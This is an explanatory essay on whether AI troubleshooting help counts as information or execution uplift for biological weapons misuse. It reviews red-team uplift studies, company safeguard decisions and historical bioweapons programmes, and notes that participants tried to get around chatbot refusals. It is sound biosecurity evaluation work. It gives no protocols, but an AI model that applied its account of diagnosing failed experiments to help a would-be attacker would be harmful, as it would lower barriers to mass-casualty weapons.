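# Interactive troubleshooting in AI misuse: between giving information and doing the work

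## What troubleshooting help is, and how it differs from telling and doing

In interactive troubleshooting, a person tries a task, fails, shows an AI model what went wrong, gets advice fitted to that failure and tries again. People do this every day with chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly for harmless ends. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed twelve scientists who work in laboratories or in the field. Eight used AI for programming and debugging, and three had used it on faulty hardware. One of the three, a psychology student, nearly cancelled a day of booked participants because of a problem with a graphics card. With ChatGPT, she went through the possible causes, the workarounds and the checks she could run herself before turning to a specialist.

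Someone could use the same kind of help to grow a dangerous microbe or break into a computer network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists troubleshooting among the kinds of help that general-purpose AI can already give someone trying to make biological or chemical weapons. How worrying this is depends partly on what kind of help troubleshooting is. It doesn't fit well into either of the two natural categories of AI assistance, telling people things and doing things for them.

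### Uplift and its two kinds

The size of such help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other resources they have, such as the internet. A fact that anyone could find in a minute with a search engine therefore gives almost no uplift, however alarming it looks in a chat window. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines uplift as a ratio, U = (performance with AI) ÷ (performance without it). If one in ten beginners completes a task without AI and three in ten complete it with a model, U is 3. A value of 1 means no gain. The ratio doesn't show the starting level, since a rise from 1% to 3% also gives 3, and it is undefined if nobody succeeds without AI.

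Information uplift comes from facts, plans or instructions that a person must then act on. Execution uplift comes from the AI carrying out steps of the task itself. This usually takes an agent, an AI system that uses tools, sees the results and chooses its next step without a person relaying messages. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) makes the same distinction for office work, where a person runs the back-and-forth with an ordinary chatbot but an agent runs it alone.

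Researchers define "uplift" differently, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK AI Safety Institute ties the word to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next. The same guidelines criticize the term for presuming improvement, when AI can also leave people no better off or make them worse.

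"Execution" also has more than one meaning. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) uses "execution" uplift to mean a boost to people's own work across all the tasks in an attack, as opposed to help in getting started. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) uses "real uplift" to mean that a beginner becomes able to do a complex technical job competently. Someone could gain that ability from words alone, without the AI using any tools. Only the narrower sense of execution, in which the AI itself carries out steps, separates telling from doing.

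### The troubleshooting loop

Troubleshooting is a cycle of six steps: attempt, failure, report, diagnosis, fix and new attempt. The user has to make the attempt before there is anything to discuss. When something fails, the user also has to notice. This is often easy with software, because a program that crashes stops and prints an error message, but a living culture can go wrong for days without any obvious sign.

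Next the user reports the failure in a form the model can take in, such as a pasted error message, a photograph, or a sentence about a smell. This loses a lot of detail, and in some places the user cannot report anything until the work is over. A biochemist told Hou and colleagues that she works in gloves with reagents on them and follows a laminated sheet she can spray clean. A nuclear fusion laboratory in the same study bans phones and laptops because of the contamination they could bring in.

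Diagnosis is the model's main contribution. *Operon-S1* (2026), which describes a controller for biomedical AI agents, includes a compact version of this task. The agent receives a protocol (the written procedure for an experiment) and a reported failure, and must name the step that caused the failure and the change that fixes it. On 62 such problems, the agent got 780 of 1,060 graded answers right. Fourteen of the problems accounted for 191 of the 280 wrong answers, so most of its errors were repeated failures on the same few problems. A user stuck on one of those gains little by asking again in the same words.

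The fix is often a single change, so the next attempt also tests the diagnosis, because a failure that persists probably had a different cause. If eight causes are equally likely at the start and each round rules out half of those remaining, three rounds leave one. Real failures are messier, since two causes can act at once and users change things without mentioning it, but the example shows how a model whose first answer is mediocre may still help a patient user succeed.

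### A cloudy flask and a crashing script

Suppose a beginner grows baker's yeast in a flask of sugar broth for a school project and finds the next morning that the broth has gone cloudy. Another beginner has written a short script to average a year of temperature readings from a garden in Scotland, and the script crashes.

| Kind of help | Cloudy yeast culture | Crashing data script |
|---|---|---|
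| A written guide | How to prepare the broth, add the yeast and keep it warm | How to load a table and average a column |
| A troubleshooter | A judgement on this flask, and one thing to change next time | The cause of this error, and a corrected line to paste in |
| A system that does the work | A robot laboratory that grows and measures the cultures and returns the readings | An agent that runs the script, repairs it and returns the average |

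The pupil photographs the flask and asks how to rescue it. Yeast turns a clear broth cloudy when it grows well, but so do stray bacteria, and a photograph may not show which is present. A good troubleshooter therefore asks for something the picture lacks, such as the smell. For *Creativity in the BioFoundry*, Tian and Sterman (2026) interviewed nine practitioners about automated laboratories. One of them used to catch failures by smell on opening the incubator, where yeast smelled like "beer" or like "garbage". If the pupil reports garbage, the model suspects bacteria and proposes a fresh batch, with a second flask beside it that holds broth and no yeast. If both flasks are cloudy the next morning, something was evidently already living in the broth or on the glass, so the yeast was not the source of the problem.

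The script stops with an error because it found text where it needed a number. The user pastes in the error message, and the model asks for the lines of the file around that point. One of them contains "n/a", which the sensor wrote while its battery was flat. The model supplies a line of code that skips such entries. The script now finishes and gives an average of 30 degrees, which the user pastes in with thanks. That is too high for a Scottish garden if the readings are in Celsius. Somebody had switched the sensor to Fahrenheit halfway through the year, and the script was averaging the two scales.

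A system that does the work on the script needs only access to the file and permission to run code. It can read the error, edit, run the script again and report a number. To do the work on the yeast, it needs machinery such as a biofoundry, an automated laboratory of liquid-handling robots, incubators and measuring instruments. Somebody must first translate the bench procedure into machine steps, and nobody can adjust a run once it has started. Failures then appear as data, and Tian and Sterman's interviewees described tracing one to a worn pipette whose pressure log showed a sudden drop. Other faults don't show up in the logs. One scientist pointed out that a heater can record the correct temperature while a gap under the plate keeps the sample cooler. He said he would think to check for this because he had done the same step by hand in a water bath.

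Automation moves troubleshooting to whoever runs the machines, and the work still draws on bench experience. An AI that could both run the machines and diagnose their failures would take over that work too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) identifies the distinctive danger of automated science as a single system that combines knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution.

### How troubleshooting differs from instructions

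Unlike a written guide, which is the same for every reader, troubleshooting depends on the user's own situation, and it goes wrong when the model guesses at that situation. While preparing their study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues let volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio. They repeatedly ran into what they came to call the "red-button" problem, in which the model confidently told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A later model, ChatGPT o1, seemed to be free of this problem, but users found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work down. These observations come from a small pilot and were not counted, but they show how advice can sound right for laboratories in general and still be useless for the user's particular machine.

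Troubleshooting can also continue after a failed attempt, when a guide has nothing more to offer. Each round brings in evidence that no author of a guide could have had. A round takes a few seconds for the script and a night for the yeast. In a professional wet lab, where people handle cells and liquids, it can take weeks of work and use up a stock of expensive material. Repetition is therefore a much bigger advantage in software than in biology.

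Troubleshooting help can also catch errors that the user did not know to ask about. The script's owner thought the job was finished, so they had no reason to search the web for a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) identifies this as a difference between language models and search engines, because a model can "proactively point out variables that the user did not know to inquire about". Sandbrink was describing a potential of the technology in mid-2023 and had not measured it. The model also needs some clue to the error. If the user had not mentioned the average of 30 degrees, the model would have had no reason to bring up Fahrenheit.

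### What stays with the user

Even with good advice, the person being helped still has to supply the materials, do the physical work and observe the results. The model has only what they choose to photograph or think to mention. They also have to decide whether to go on, which is harder than it looks. One neuroscientist in the study by Hou and colleagues spends six months acquiring and training rats and then eight hours or more on a single operation, so he weighs whatever time AI might save against the months he could lose to one wrong answer. A fusion scientist in the same study complained that ChatGPT sounds completely certain even when it is wrong. An expert may catch the bad advice, but a beginner who needs a lot of help is less likely to.

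With the script, much less is left to the user, who needs no special materials and hardly any manual skill, and can paste in each correction without understanding it.

### Tacit knowledge

Much of what the user has to bring is tacit knowledge, know-how that people seldom or never write down. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) describe three kinds, following a classification by Harry Collins that Revill and Jefferson had applied to biological weapons programmes. Some scholars think missing know-how was a serious obstacle for those programmes.

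Weak tacit knowledge can be put into words but hasn't been written down. For example, a cook knows that the left side of the oven runs hot and turns the tray halfway through, but the recipe doesn't mention it. Sometimes nobody thought to record such knowledge, and sometimes, as the blog Commoncog notes in its account of Collins, people prefer to keep it to themselves. They can explain it completely once somebody asks the right question.

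Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Riding a bicycle is the standard example, and Jefferson and colleagues quote the view that nobody can pass on such skill unless the recipient learns by doing. A photograph can help a little by showing a grip or the colour of a healthy culture, but Hou and colleagues observe that even video leaves out how a fusion fuel capsule feels through a precision tool. Smell can be partly conveyed in words. The pupil can describe a smell as "garbage" and the model can explain what that probably means, but this exchange doesn't pass on a trained sense of smell.

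Communal tacit knowledge develops among people with different specialities who work together. When a plumber, an electrician and a tiler refit a bathroom, they settle among themselves where a pipe can run, and none of them could have planned the room alone. They could put some of this knowledge into words. Sandbrink expects AI laboratory assistants to lower the barriers that weak and communal tacit knowledge form, because a model can draw on many disciplines at once, but to have little effect on somatic skills such as handling a pipette. That seems right for weak tacit knowledge but may overstate the effect on the communal kind, since knowing what each trade knows is different from having the habits of a crew that has refitted many bathrooms together.

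The boundaries can also move. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on a RAND paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, highlights their points that knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words, and that what looks like a single skill may be made up of separate abilities, several of which an AI could explain. If so, how much of a task can't be put into words has to be worked out case by case. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has a scale of laboratory skills that is relevant to the same problem.

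### Information, execution or a kind of its own

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* says that AI changes a great deal if the hard part of making a biological weapon is finding information, but changes less for now if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice. Troubleshooting is hard to place in this division because it could count as information, execution, or a separate kind of help. The pupil with the flask received only words and did all the work, which makes the help look like information. Yet those words were in no guide. They responded to the state of that flask that morning, much as a teacher standing at the bench would have done. The owner of the script received finished lines of code and only had to paste them in and press a key, which an agent could have pressed just as well.

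## Why biosecurity researchers turned to troubleshooting from 2024

In 2023, most of the worry about chatbots and biological weapons was about information, such as whether a model would tell a malicious user which microbe to choose or how to grow it. By the middle of 2025, leading AI companies were also testing whether their models could work out why an experiment had failed. The argument for this change began with an old case in which a scientist had the written instructions but still failed.

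### The cult that had the protocols

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its lead scientist, Seiichi Endo, had a doctorate in virology. In 2023, Sandbrink discussed two of the cult's failures, which seem to have had different causes.

One failure may have happened because Endo, on one account, did not understand the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A textbook could have explained this to him, and ChatGPT explained it readily when Sandbrink tried it in June 2023.

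The other failure is harder to blame on missing information. Endo had access to the relevant protocols but still couldn't turn a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax into the dangerous form. Sandbrink suggested that Endo might have succeeded with an AI laboratory assistant that gave him tailored instructions and helped him troubleshoot.

Nobody can check whether a model would have helped Endo, who would have had to notice what was going wrong and describe it well enough for the model to diagnose. Sandbrink also acknowledges that the cult had other reasons for failing, and calls the risks largely speculative. But the case shows that a trained scientist can have the right document and still be stuck, which a study that measures only access to facts would miss.

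Sandbrink raised a second worry that depends less on how good the help is. If AI assistants make a difficult laboratory task look achievable, more people may attempt it, which raises the chance that somebody succeeds.

There was very little evidence on any of this in 2023. Sandbrink cites a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to identify four microbes that could cause a pandemic and learn how someone might obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it couldn't show uplift. Sandbrink called for controlled studies, and two appeared in early 2024.

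### Two controlled studies of written answers

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a red-team exercise at RAND, in which people played the attacker. Twelve main teams of three people each received one of four fictional scenarios and wrote a plan for a biological attack. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two had the internet and one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

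Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers calculated each plan's viability as the geometric mean of its biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O), V = √(B × O). The geometric mean suits attack plans because an attack fails if either half of the plan is hopeless. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets a viability of 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

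Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the 3.52 averaged by teams without one, for an uplift ratio of 0.94. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%.

With only twelve teams, however, the study could have detected a change of about one point on the scale but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. One of the chatbots also refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. The study therefore measured how much the models helped with their safeguards on, which is less than they could have helped without them.

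The people on a team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. The researchers added a team that was skilled with language models but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to diligent reading of scientific papers. Its lead is uncertain, because fewer experts marked its plan and it skipped the round of discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. If its plan had gone through that round, it would probably have fallen below the best ordinary team's 5.11.

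The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, describes an experiment with 100 people who worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet. The other half also had GPT-4, and the biologists in that half got a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

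Every participant wrote answers to five research tasks, which together covered the steps from the first idea for an attack to the release of a microbe. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes. Specialists then marked the answers on a ten-point scale without knowing who had used GPT-4.

| Measure | Gain for experts with GPT-4 | Gain for students with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: did the answer include all the key steps? | +0.88 | +0.25 |
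| Completeness: did it include the details needed to carry them out? | +0.82 | +0.41 |

The experts gained more, but the table can't show that expertise was the reason. The students used the ordinary GPT-4 and spent part of their time trying to get around its refusals.

OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant, and that conclusion depends on how it corrected for multiple comparisons. The study had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, which makes fifty comparisons. With a threshold of 5% for each, about two or three would look significant by chance even if GPT-4 were useless. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Applied to all fifty, it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001.

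Critics objected to the correction. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the results would have counted as significant without it. OpenAI conceded much the same about total accuracy in a footnote. The company also pointed out that such methods guard against false alarms, but that missing a real danger may be the more serious mistake in a safety test. GPT-4 probably helped the experts write somewhat better answers, but the study was too small to be sure.

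### Why attention moved to failed experiments

The two teams' observations during their planning studies gave researchers a reason to study troubleshooting, which a null result on planning doesn't do by itself.

Both studies found that much of the dangerous information was already public. Mouton and colleagues found that the most worrying answers in their chat logs generally matched material on the open internet, some of it on the public information pages of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI was surprised by how much its participants could find with a search engine. Yet biological attacks have remained very rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that lists 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years. OpenAI concluded that the bottleneck was more likely to be something other than information, such as access to a laboratory or expertise in microbiology.

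That inference is reasonable but incomplete. Biological attacks might be rare mainly because very few people want to carry one out, in which case their rarity is weak evidence of how hard the laboratory work is. The RAND team that read papers also did well, which suggests that a lack of information still held the other teams back. Public knowledge is of limited use to people who don't find it or can't understand it.

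The stronger reason to look elsewhere was that neither study could have detected help with a failed experiment, because participants did no laboratory work. They could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, but only about a text, and their work ended once they had written their answer. Mouton and colleagues state that their scores leave out the laboratory work, which they expected to be harder than the planning.

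OpenAI tried to measure some practical know-how with its completeness score, which was meant to show whether an answer contained the tacit information a step required. But graders could only give credit for what participants had written, so the score captured weak tacit knowledge at best and could not reflect a person's manual skill.

The accuracy scoring had a similar limit. Anyone who missed an early step lost the points for later steps that depended on it. Walsh objected that someone who made one early mistake could therefore score much like someone who knew nothing. In a laboratory, a troubleshooter might find the first person's error in a few rounds, whereas the second person would have no experiment to fix.

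In a January 2024 report, OpenAI already listed help with troubleshooting laboratory procedures among the things a malicious user might want from a powerful model. It also complained that there were too few tests to judge how realistic such uses were.

### Images and voice at the bench

On 10 July 2024, OpenAI announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, that would put people in a wet lab. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 had asked the national laboratories to help evaluate the biological capabilities of advanced AI, so government policy also supported this kind of research.

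One of the two reasons OpenAI (2024) gave in the announcement for going beyond its earlier work was that written tasks didn't fully capture the skills of benchwork. Its example was mass spectrometry, a technique for identifying molecules by their mass. Someone may know that an experiment calls for it, and even be able to write out the steps, without being able to do it properly on a real sample.

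The other reason was that the models had changed. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May, could work with images and speech as well as text. OpenAI suggested that users could show the model laboratory equipment they didn't recognise and ask about it, and could troubleshoot "visually through the camera" instead of writing a description. This could help with the reporting step of the troubleshooting loop, since a picture may include a detail that a beginner wouldn't think to mention.

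The plan was to have people perform and troubleshoot safe, standard tasks, such as keeping cells alive in a dish, as stand-ins for more dangerous work. OpenAI said that both experts and novices would take part, but the laboratory's announcement mentions only experts. The difference matters because testing experts with a chatbot tells us little about whether beginners could manage the same tasks. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said that earlier experiments had looked only at written tasks, with text going into and out of the model. It wanted to fill a gap, since nobody had assessed how models that can see and hear might lower the barrier for people without expertise.

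The pilot that Los Alamos eventually published had ten participants, all beginners. The team had already dropped the camera and voice because volunteers in the preparatory sessions found them distracting and mostly relied on the written instructions.

On 26 July 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, published *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse* by Sophie Rose and colleagues. The paper rates help with troubleshooting practical laboratory tasks separately for different types of actor. Separate ratings make sense because a failed experiment may stop a lone beginner who has nobody to ask, while a scientist in a state weapons programme can ask a colleague. Advice from a model could therefore decide whether the beginner succeeds but only save the scientist some time. It may not help some actors at all if they can't carry out the fix or tell whether it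 worked.

### Company tests and the safeguards of 2025

AI companies began including troubleshooting in their own safety tests during 2024. Late that year OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The safety tests OpenAI published for o1 included questions about laboratory work that had gone wrong, some with images, as well as written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon.

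In May 2025, Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had applied to any earlier model, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. They include tighter security against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block those classified as dangerous. Anthropic applied the protections because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could give a beginner serious help towards a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so.

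The testing included laboratory troubleshooting, but its most prominent figure came from a planning trial that was more like RAND's study than laboratory work. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at that level, but the difference was large enough that it could not be sure the stronger protections were unnecessary.

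The figure also weakens one of the original arguments for looking beyond information. In the RAND exercise, the ratio had been 0.94. The two trials had different tasks, participants and scoring, so comparing the ratios doesn't show how much the models had improved. But by 2025 a written planning test could show a large gain from AI, which the studies of early 2024 had not found. Information uplift had become a concern again, alongside troubleshooting.

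OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for the user. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology under its own safety rules and turned on the matching safeguards. OpenAI also did this as a precaution, saying it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Troubleshooting made up a larger share of OpenAI's published biology tests than of the case Anthropic made. OpenAI's tests covered virology problems with images, faulty protocols and know-how that people rarely write down, as well as long written questions about weapons. OpenAI did not present any one of these tests as the trigger for its safeguards. Both companies judged their results as a whole and activated safeguards because they couldn't rule out a danger, rather than because of a troubleshooting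 score.

Interest in the measure extended beyond American companies. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed the risks of 18 models from China, the United States and Europe. One of its three biological and chemical tests required models to find errors in laboratory protocols and troubleshoot them. The lab said it included this test because the skill could significantly lower the technical barriers to building a biological weapon.

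Forecasters also used troubleshooting as a marker of danger. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The survey then asked them to suppose that AI models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and the estimate rose to 1.5%. This fivefold increase reflects all the abilities combined, and the estimates are judgements about a possible future, with no record of past cases to check them against.

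### Public facts, better models and worn-out tests

Three developments drove the shift at different times. The first was the public availability of dangerous facts. A model adds little by repeating what is already public, so the studies of early 2024 led researchers towards laboratory work.

The same argument applies less clearly to troubleshooting. OpenAI found in January 2024 that a quick search also turned up troubleshooting tips for dangerous work. But a tip on a web page describes somebody else's failure. The reader still has to judge whether it fits their own, and a beginner may be unable to choose between ten plausible tips. No study had yet measured whether a model could make that choice for them.

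Improvements in the models came next. The ability to handle images and voice made help at the bench seem realistic enough to test, and OpenAI gave it as a reason for the Los Alamos study. Better reasoning may have mattered more in practice, since it should help a model rule out causes. The "red-button" problem that Romero-Severson and colleagues ran into seemed to go away with o1, but this is only a hint because they didn't properly compare o1 with the earlier model.

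Saturation later affected knowledge tests. A test is saturated when so many models score near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. In Shanghai AI Lab's results, four models from different companies tied at 98.2% on HumanEval, an older coding test, but scored between 8.5% and 61.2% on GAIA, a test of practical tasks that take several steps. Tests of biological knowledge were running into the same problem as models improved, and questions about failed experiments left more room for scores to differ.

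Saturation can't have started the shift, though. In the RAND study, no plan reached even the "satisfactory" part of the scale, with or without a chatbot, so nobody could have said at the beginning of 2024 that AI had mastered attack planning. Saturation better explains why companies kept troubleshooting questions in their tests. By mid-2025, Shanghai AI Lab rated the risk from protocol troubleshooting one step lower than the risk from hazardous biological knowledge. This would be expected if models had learned the facts before they learned to diagnose problems, but the knowledge rating also accounted for how readily models refused to answer, so the two ratings don't compare ability alone.

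## The view that troubleshooting is still information

Some researchers regard troubleshooting as information, like a written guide, because the model supplies only words. A person still has to notice what matters, report it, handle the material and judge the result, as the pupil with the cloudy flask did.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes the case most directly in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose a failed experiment, but argues that for everyone else, even flawless troubleshooting advice is "just explicit data", meaning knowledge that someone can write down. It doesn't give the reader laboratory skills or the judgement to adapt the advice to the local water, equipment and reagents.

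She also doubts that beginners can tell good advice from bad. In *Bio hazards* (2026), an article on AI and bioterrorism, she says that anyone who needs the model's help won't know when the help is wrong. Repeating the experiment may not expose a bad fix, because a beginner's second attempt can fail either because the fix was wrong or because they carried out a good fix clumsily, and the two failures may look identical. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar point about new laboratory tools in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. A beginner who tells the model "I did that and it still failed" could even lead it to abandon a correct diagnosis.

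The interviewer asked her about an assistant that could look at a dish and judge whether the cells were healthy. She doubted it was possible, because biologists recognise "happy" cells by cues they can't put into words. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, her fellow researcher Kathleen Vogel makes a similar argument about using AI to detect weapons programmes. Vogel says AI works with what people can quantify or codify, and so misses the tacit side of weapons work. This argument is the weakest part of the case. A biologist who can't explain what a happy cell looks like can still sort a thousand photographs into happy and unhappy ones, and a model can learn from the sorted photographs.

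The view also fits laboratories much better than software, where the words a user receives can themselves be the repair.

### Programmes that had the documents

Most of the evidence for the view is historical. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) draws on interviews with former weapons scientists to argue that bioweapons are slow and expensive to develop, and that the results rarely match the investment. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over about sixty years, yet its work on engineered microbes never got past the exploratory stage. Iraq spent more than $80 million in the last five years of its programme and ended up with bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents.

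The most relevant case for troubleshooting is Stepnogorsk, a Soviet facility in Kazakhstan that had to produce an anthrax weapon designed at an institute in Russia. The staff had samples and about 400 pages of documentation, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea. They tried for two years and failed. The designers then came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years. The weapon they finally produced differed from the original.

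Stepnogorsk shows that even very detailed documents can be insufficient. It is weaker evidence about what a model could do, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes no stage between reading the documents and having the designers on site. A troubleshooting model would be more like a telephone line to the designers, and we don't know how much that would have helped the staff. The last three years of the work at Stepnogorsk support her view better, because the facility still needed a long period of trial and error even with help from the people who had invented the process.

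Experts in ordinary biology didn't learn weapons work quickly either. Vector, another Soviet facility, recruited leading virologists in the 1970s. They needed about five years, even with training from scientists from an existing weapons institute. The American programme had nobody to learn from, and its former scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about the microbes they worked on.

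Some bioweapons programmes failed for reasons that had little to do with laboratory skill. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Secrecy also kept people apart, so a scientist with a problem might not know that a colleague could solve it. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) finds that such factors also held back small programmes, including South Africa's and Aum Shinrikyo's, and that working covertly makes these problems worse. Troubleshooting advice about a failed experiment would not have corrected bad management.

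Two peaceful examples from the interview better show how much words can convey. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists who measured the quality of sapphire crystals reported values so high that Western scientists suspected them of making up results. The Soviet team hung each crystal from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a visiting scientist showed British colleagues the trick of greasing the thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The British team then needed about a year to match the Soviet results. A well-informed troubleshooter could have explained the trick in one sentence, but the British team would still have needed the year of practice.

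The other example is less favourable to the view. A young researcher from Belgium spent about a year at a laboratory in New York learning to prepare an extract from cells. He eventually succeeded there, but couldn't repeat it when he went home. His colleagues suspected that the water was different. He already had the manual skill, so in Belgium he needed a diagnosis, which can be put into words.

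### Students, amateurs and a garage laboratory

Weapons programmes are unusual workplaces, but beginners doing lawful work struggle too. In 2014, Jefferson and colleagues challenged five "myths" about synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer. The first myth was that the field is removing the need for skill. They compared it with aircraft manufacture, where well-understood standard parts have not enabled just anyone to build and fly a plane.

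Their examples include iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer microbes. Senior academics typically give the teams a lot of guidance, but a researcher who followed two teams saw many cycles of failed experiments. A student on another team gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because there wasn't time to learn the basics. Amateurs in Manchester who were testing a home-made machine for copying DNA found that the hardest part was getting the samples into a gel with a micropipette, a tool for moving tiny volumes of liquid. The more experienced amateurs said the technique had taken them weeks to learn.

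But a few weeks is not much of a barrier to someone determined. The amateurs' troubles support the view only if a dangerous project needs many such skills at once. Abi Olvera argues that it does in an essay on AI for Second Thoughts. Students sometimes need more than fifty attempts before their pipetting works, and nearly every later step calls for small judgements too. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. A person working alone in a garage would often not know what they were missing, and their cultures might fail for weeks before they understood why, if they ever did.

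Part of the garage worker's problem is that nobody can tell them why the cultures are dying, which is the question people bring to a troubleshooter. Olvera doesn't treat the barrier as permanent, and expects that AI feedback on live video and automated laboratories could lower it. One reader with experience of handling DNA commented that Olvera had exaggerated the barrier, and that basic hand-eye coordination and knowing how to use a micropipette are enough for the vast majority of solutions. One comment can't settle the matter, but it shows that people who have done the work disagree about how hard it is.

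### The help that already exists

The second argument for this view, which doesn't depend on how much skill is needed, is that troubleshooting help existed long before chatbots. A biologist with a failed experiment can ask a colleague, post on a forum, call the company that sold the kit or watch a video of someone doing the same step. In January 2013, as Jefferson and colleagues describe, a network of amateur biologists opened an "Ask a Biosafety Officer" website where anyone could put questions to volunteer experts. Uplift is only what AI adds to these resources. If such help has been available for years and beginners still fail, a lack of advice may not be what stops them.

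Forum advice often fails even for professionals. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that scientists who have trouble with a kit ask colleagues online, try the fix that worked elsewhere, find that it doesn't work for them and have to devise their own. A model trained on all the forums would repeat the same fixes, although it could also prompt the user to describe how their laboratory differs from the one where the fix worked.

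People who hold this view can also cite Active Site's laboratory trial. *Bio hazards* reports that beginners in the trial, both with and without AI, named YouTube as their most useful resource. These were opinions, so they don't show how much the videos improved anyone's work. They also pose a slight problem for the view. A video is recorded information, and these beginners felt it helped them at the bench, where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people learn by working side by side.

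An official background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, described web communities as a way to transfer tacit knowledge and said that kits let less skilled people do work that once took much more skill. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, argue that this redefines tacit knowledge. In their view, such knowledge comes from experience and from working in teams, so sharing tips online doesn't transfer it.

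How well a forum can replace a model depends on who is asking. A model answers in seconds at any hour, so a problem with a script that would take a week of waiting for forum replies can take an afternoon. A model will also keep answering follow-up questions, while a volunteer may lose interest by the tenth and a supplier's help line will probably only help with its own product.

Breadth of expertise matters more as a project gets longer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the process, at each stage he mentioned something else the group would have to know, until he conceded that it wasn't so simple. No single person would have all the expertise. A model can answer questions from every speciality, which no colleague or help line can do.

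The biggest difference is privacy, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own history weakens the argument from substitutes on this point. A student with a good supervisor gains little from being able to ask in private, but someone hiding a weapons project can't safely post a photograph on a forum or ring a supplier, so they can't use most of the existing help. If secrecy damaged past programmes as much as she believes, a private adviser could be worth more to a covert group than to an honest beginner. A trial whose comparison group can seek help openly would miss this advantage.

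A commercial chatbot is only partly private, because the company that runs it can refuse requests or notice a suspicious pattern. No company watches a model that runs on the user's own computer. Neither kind would make a secretive group choose competent people over loyal ones.

### What the label leaves open

Troubleshooting could be information and still carry more than a small risk. A cookery book and a cookery teacher on the telephone both supply only words, yet many people who would ruin a sauce with the book would rescue it with the teacher. We can't work out how many from the fact that both supply information. To conclude that the risk is small, people who hold this view must also claim that words can't supply what beginners lack.

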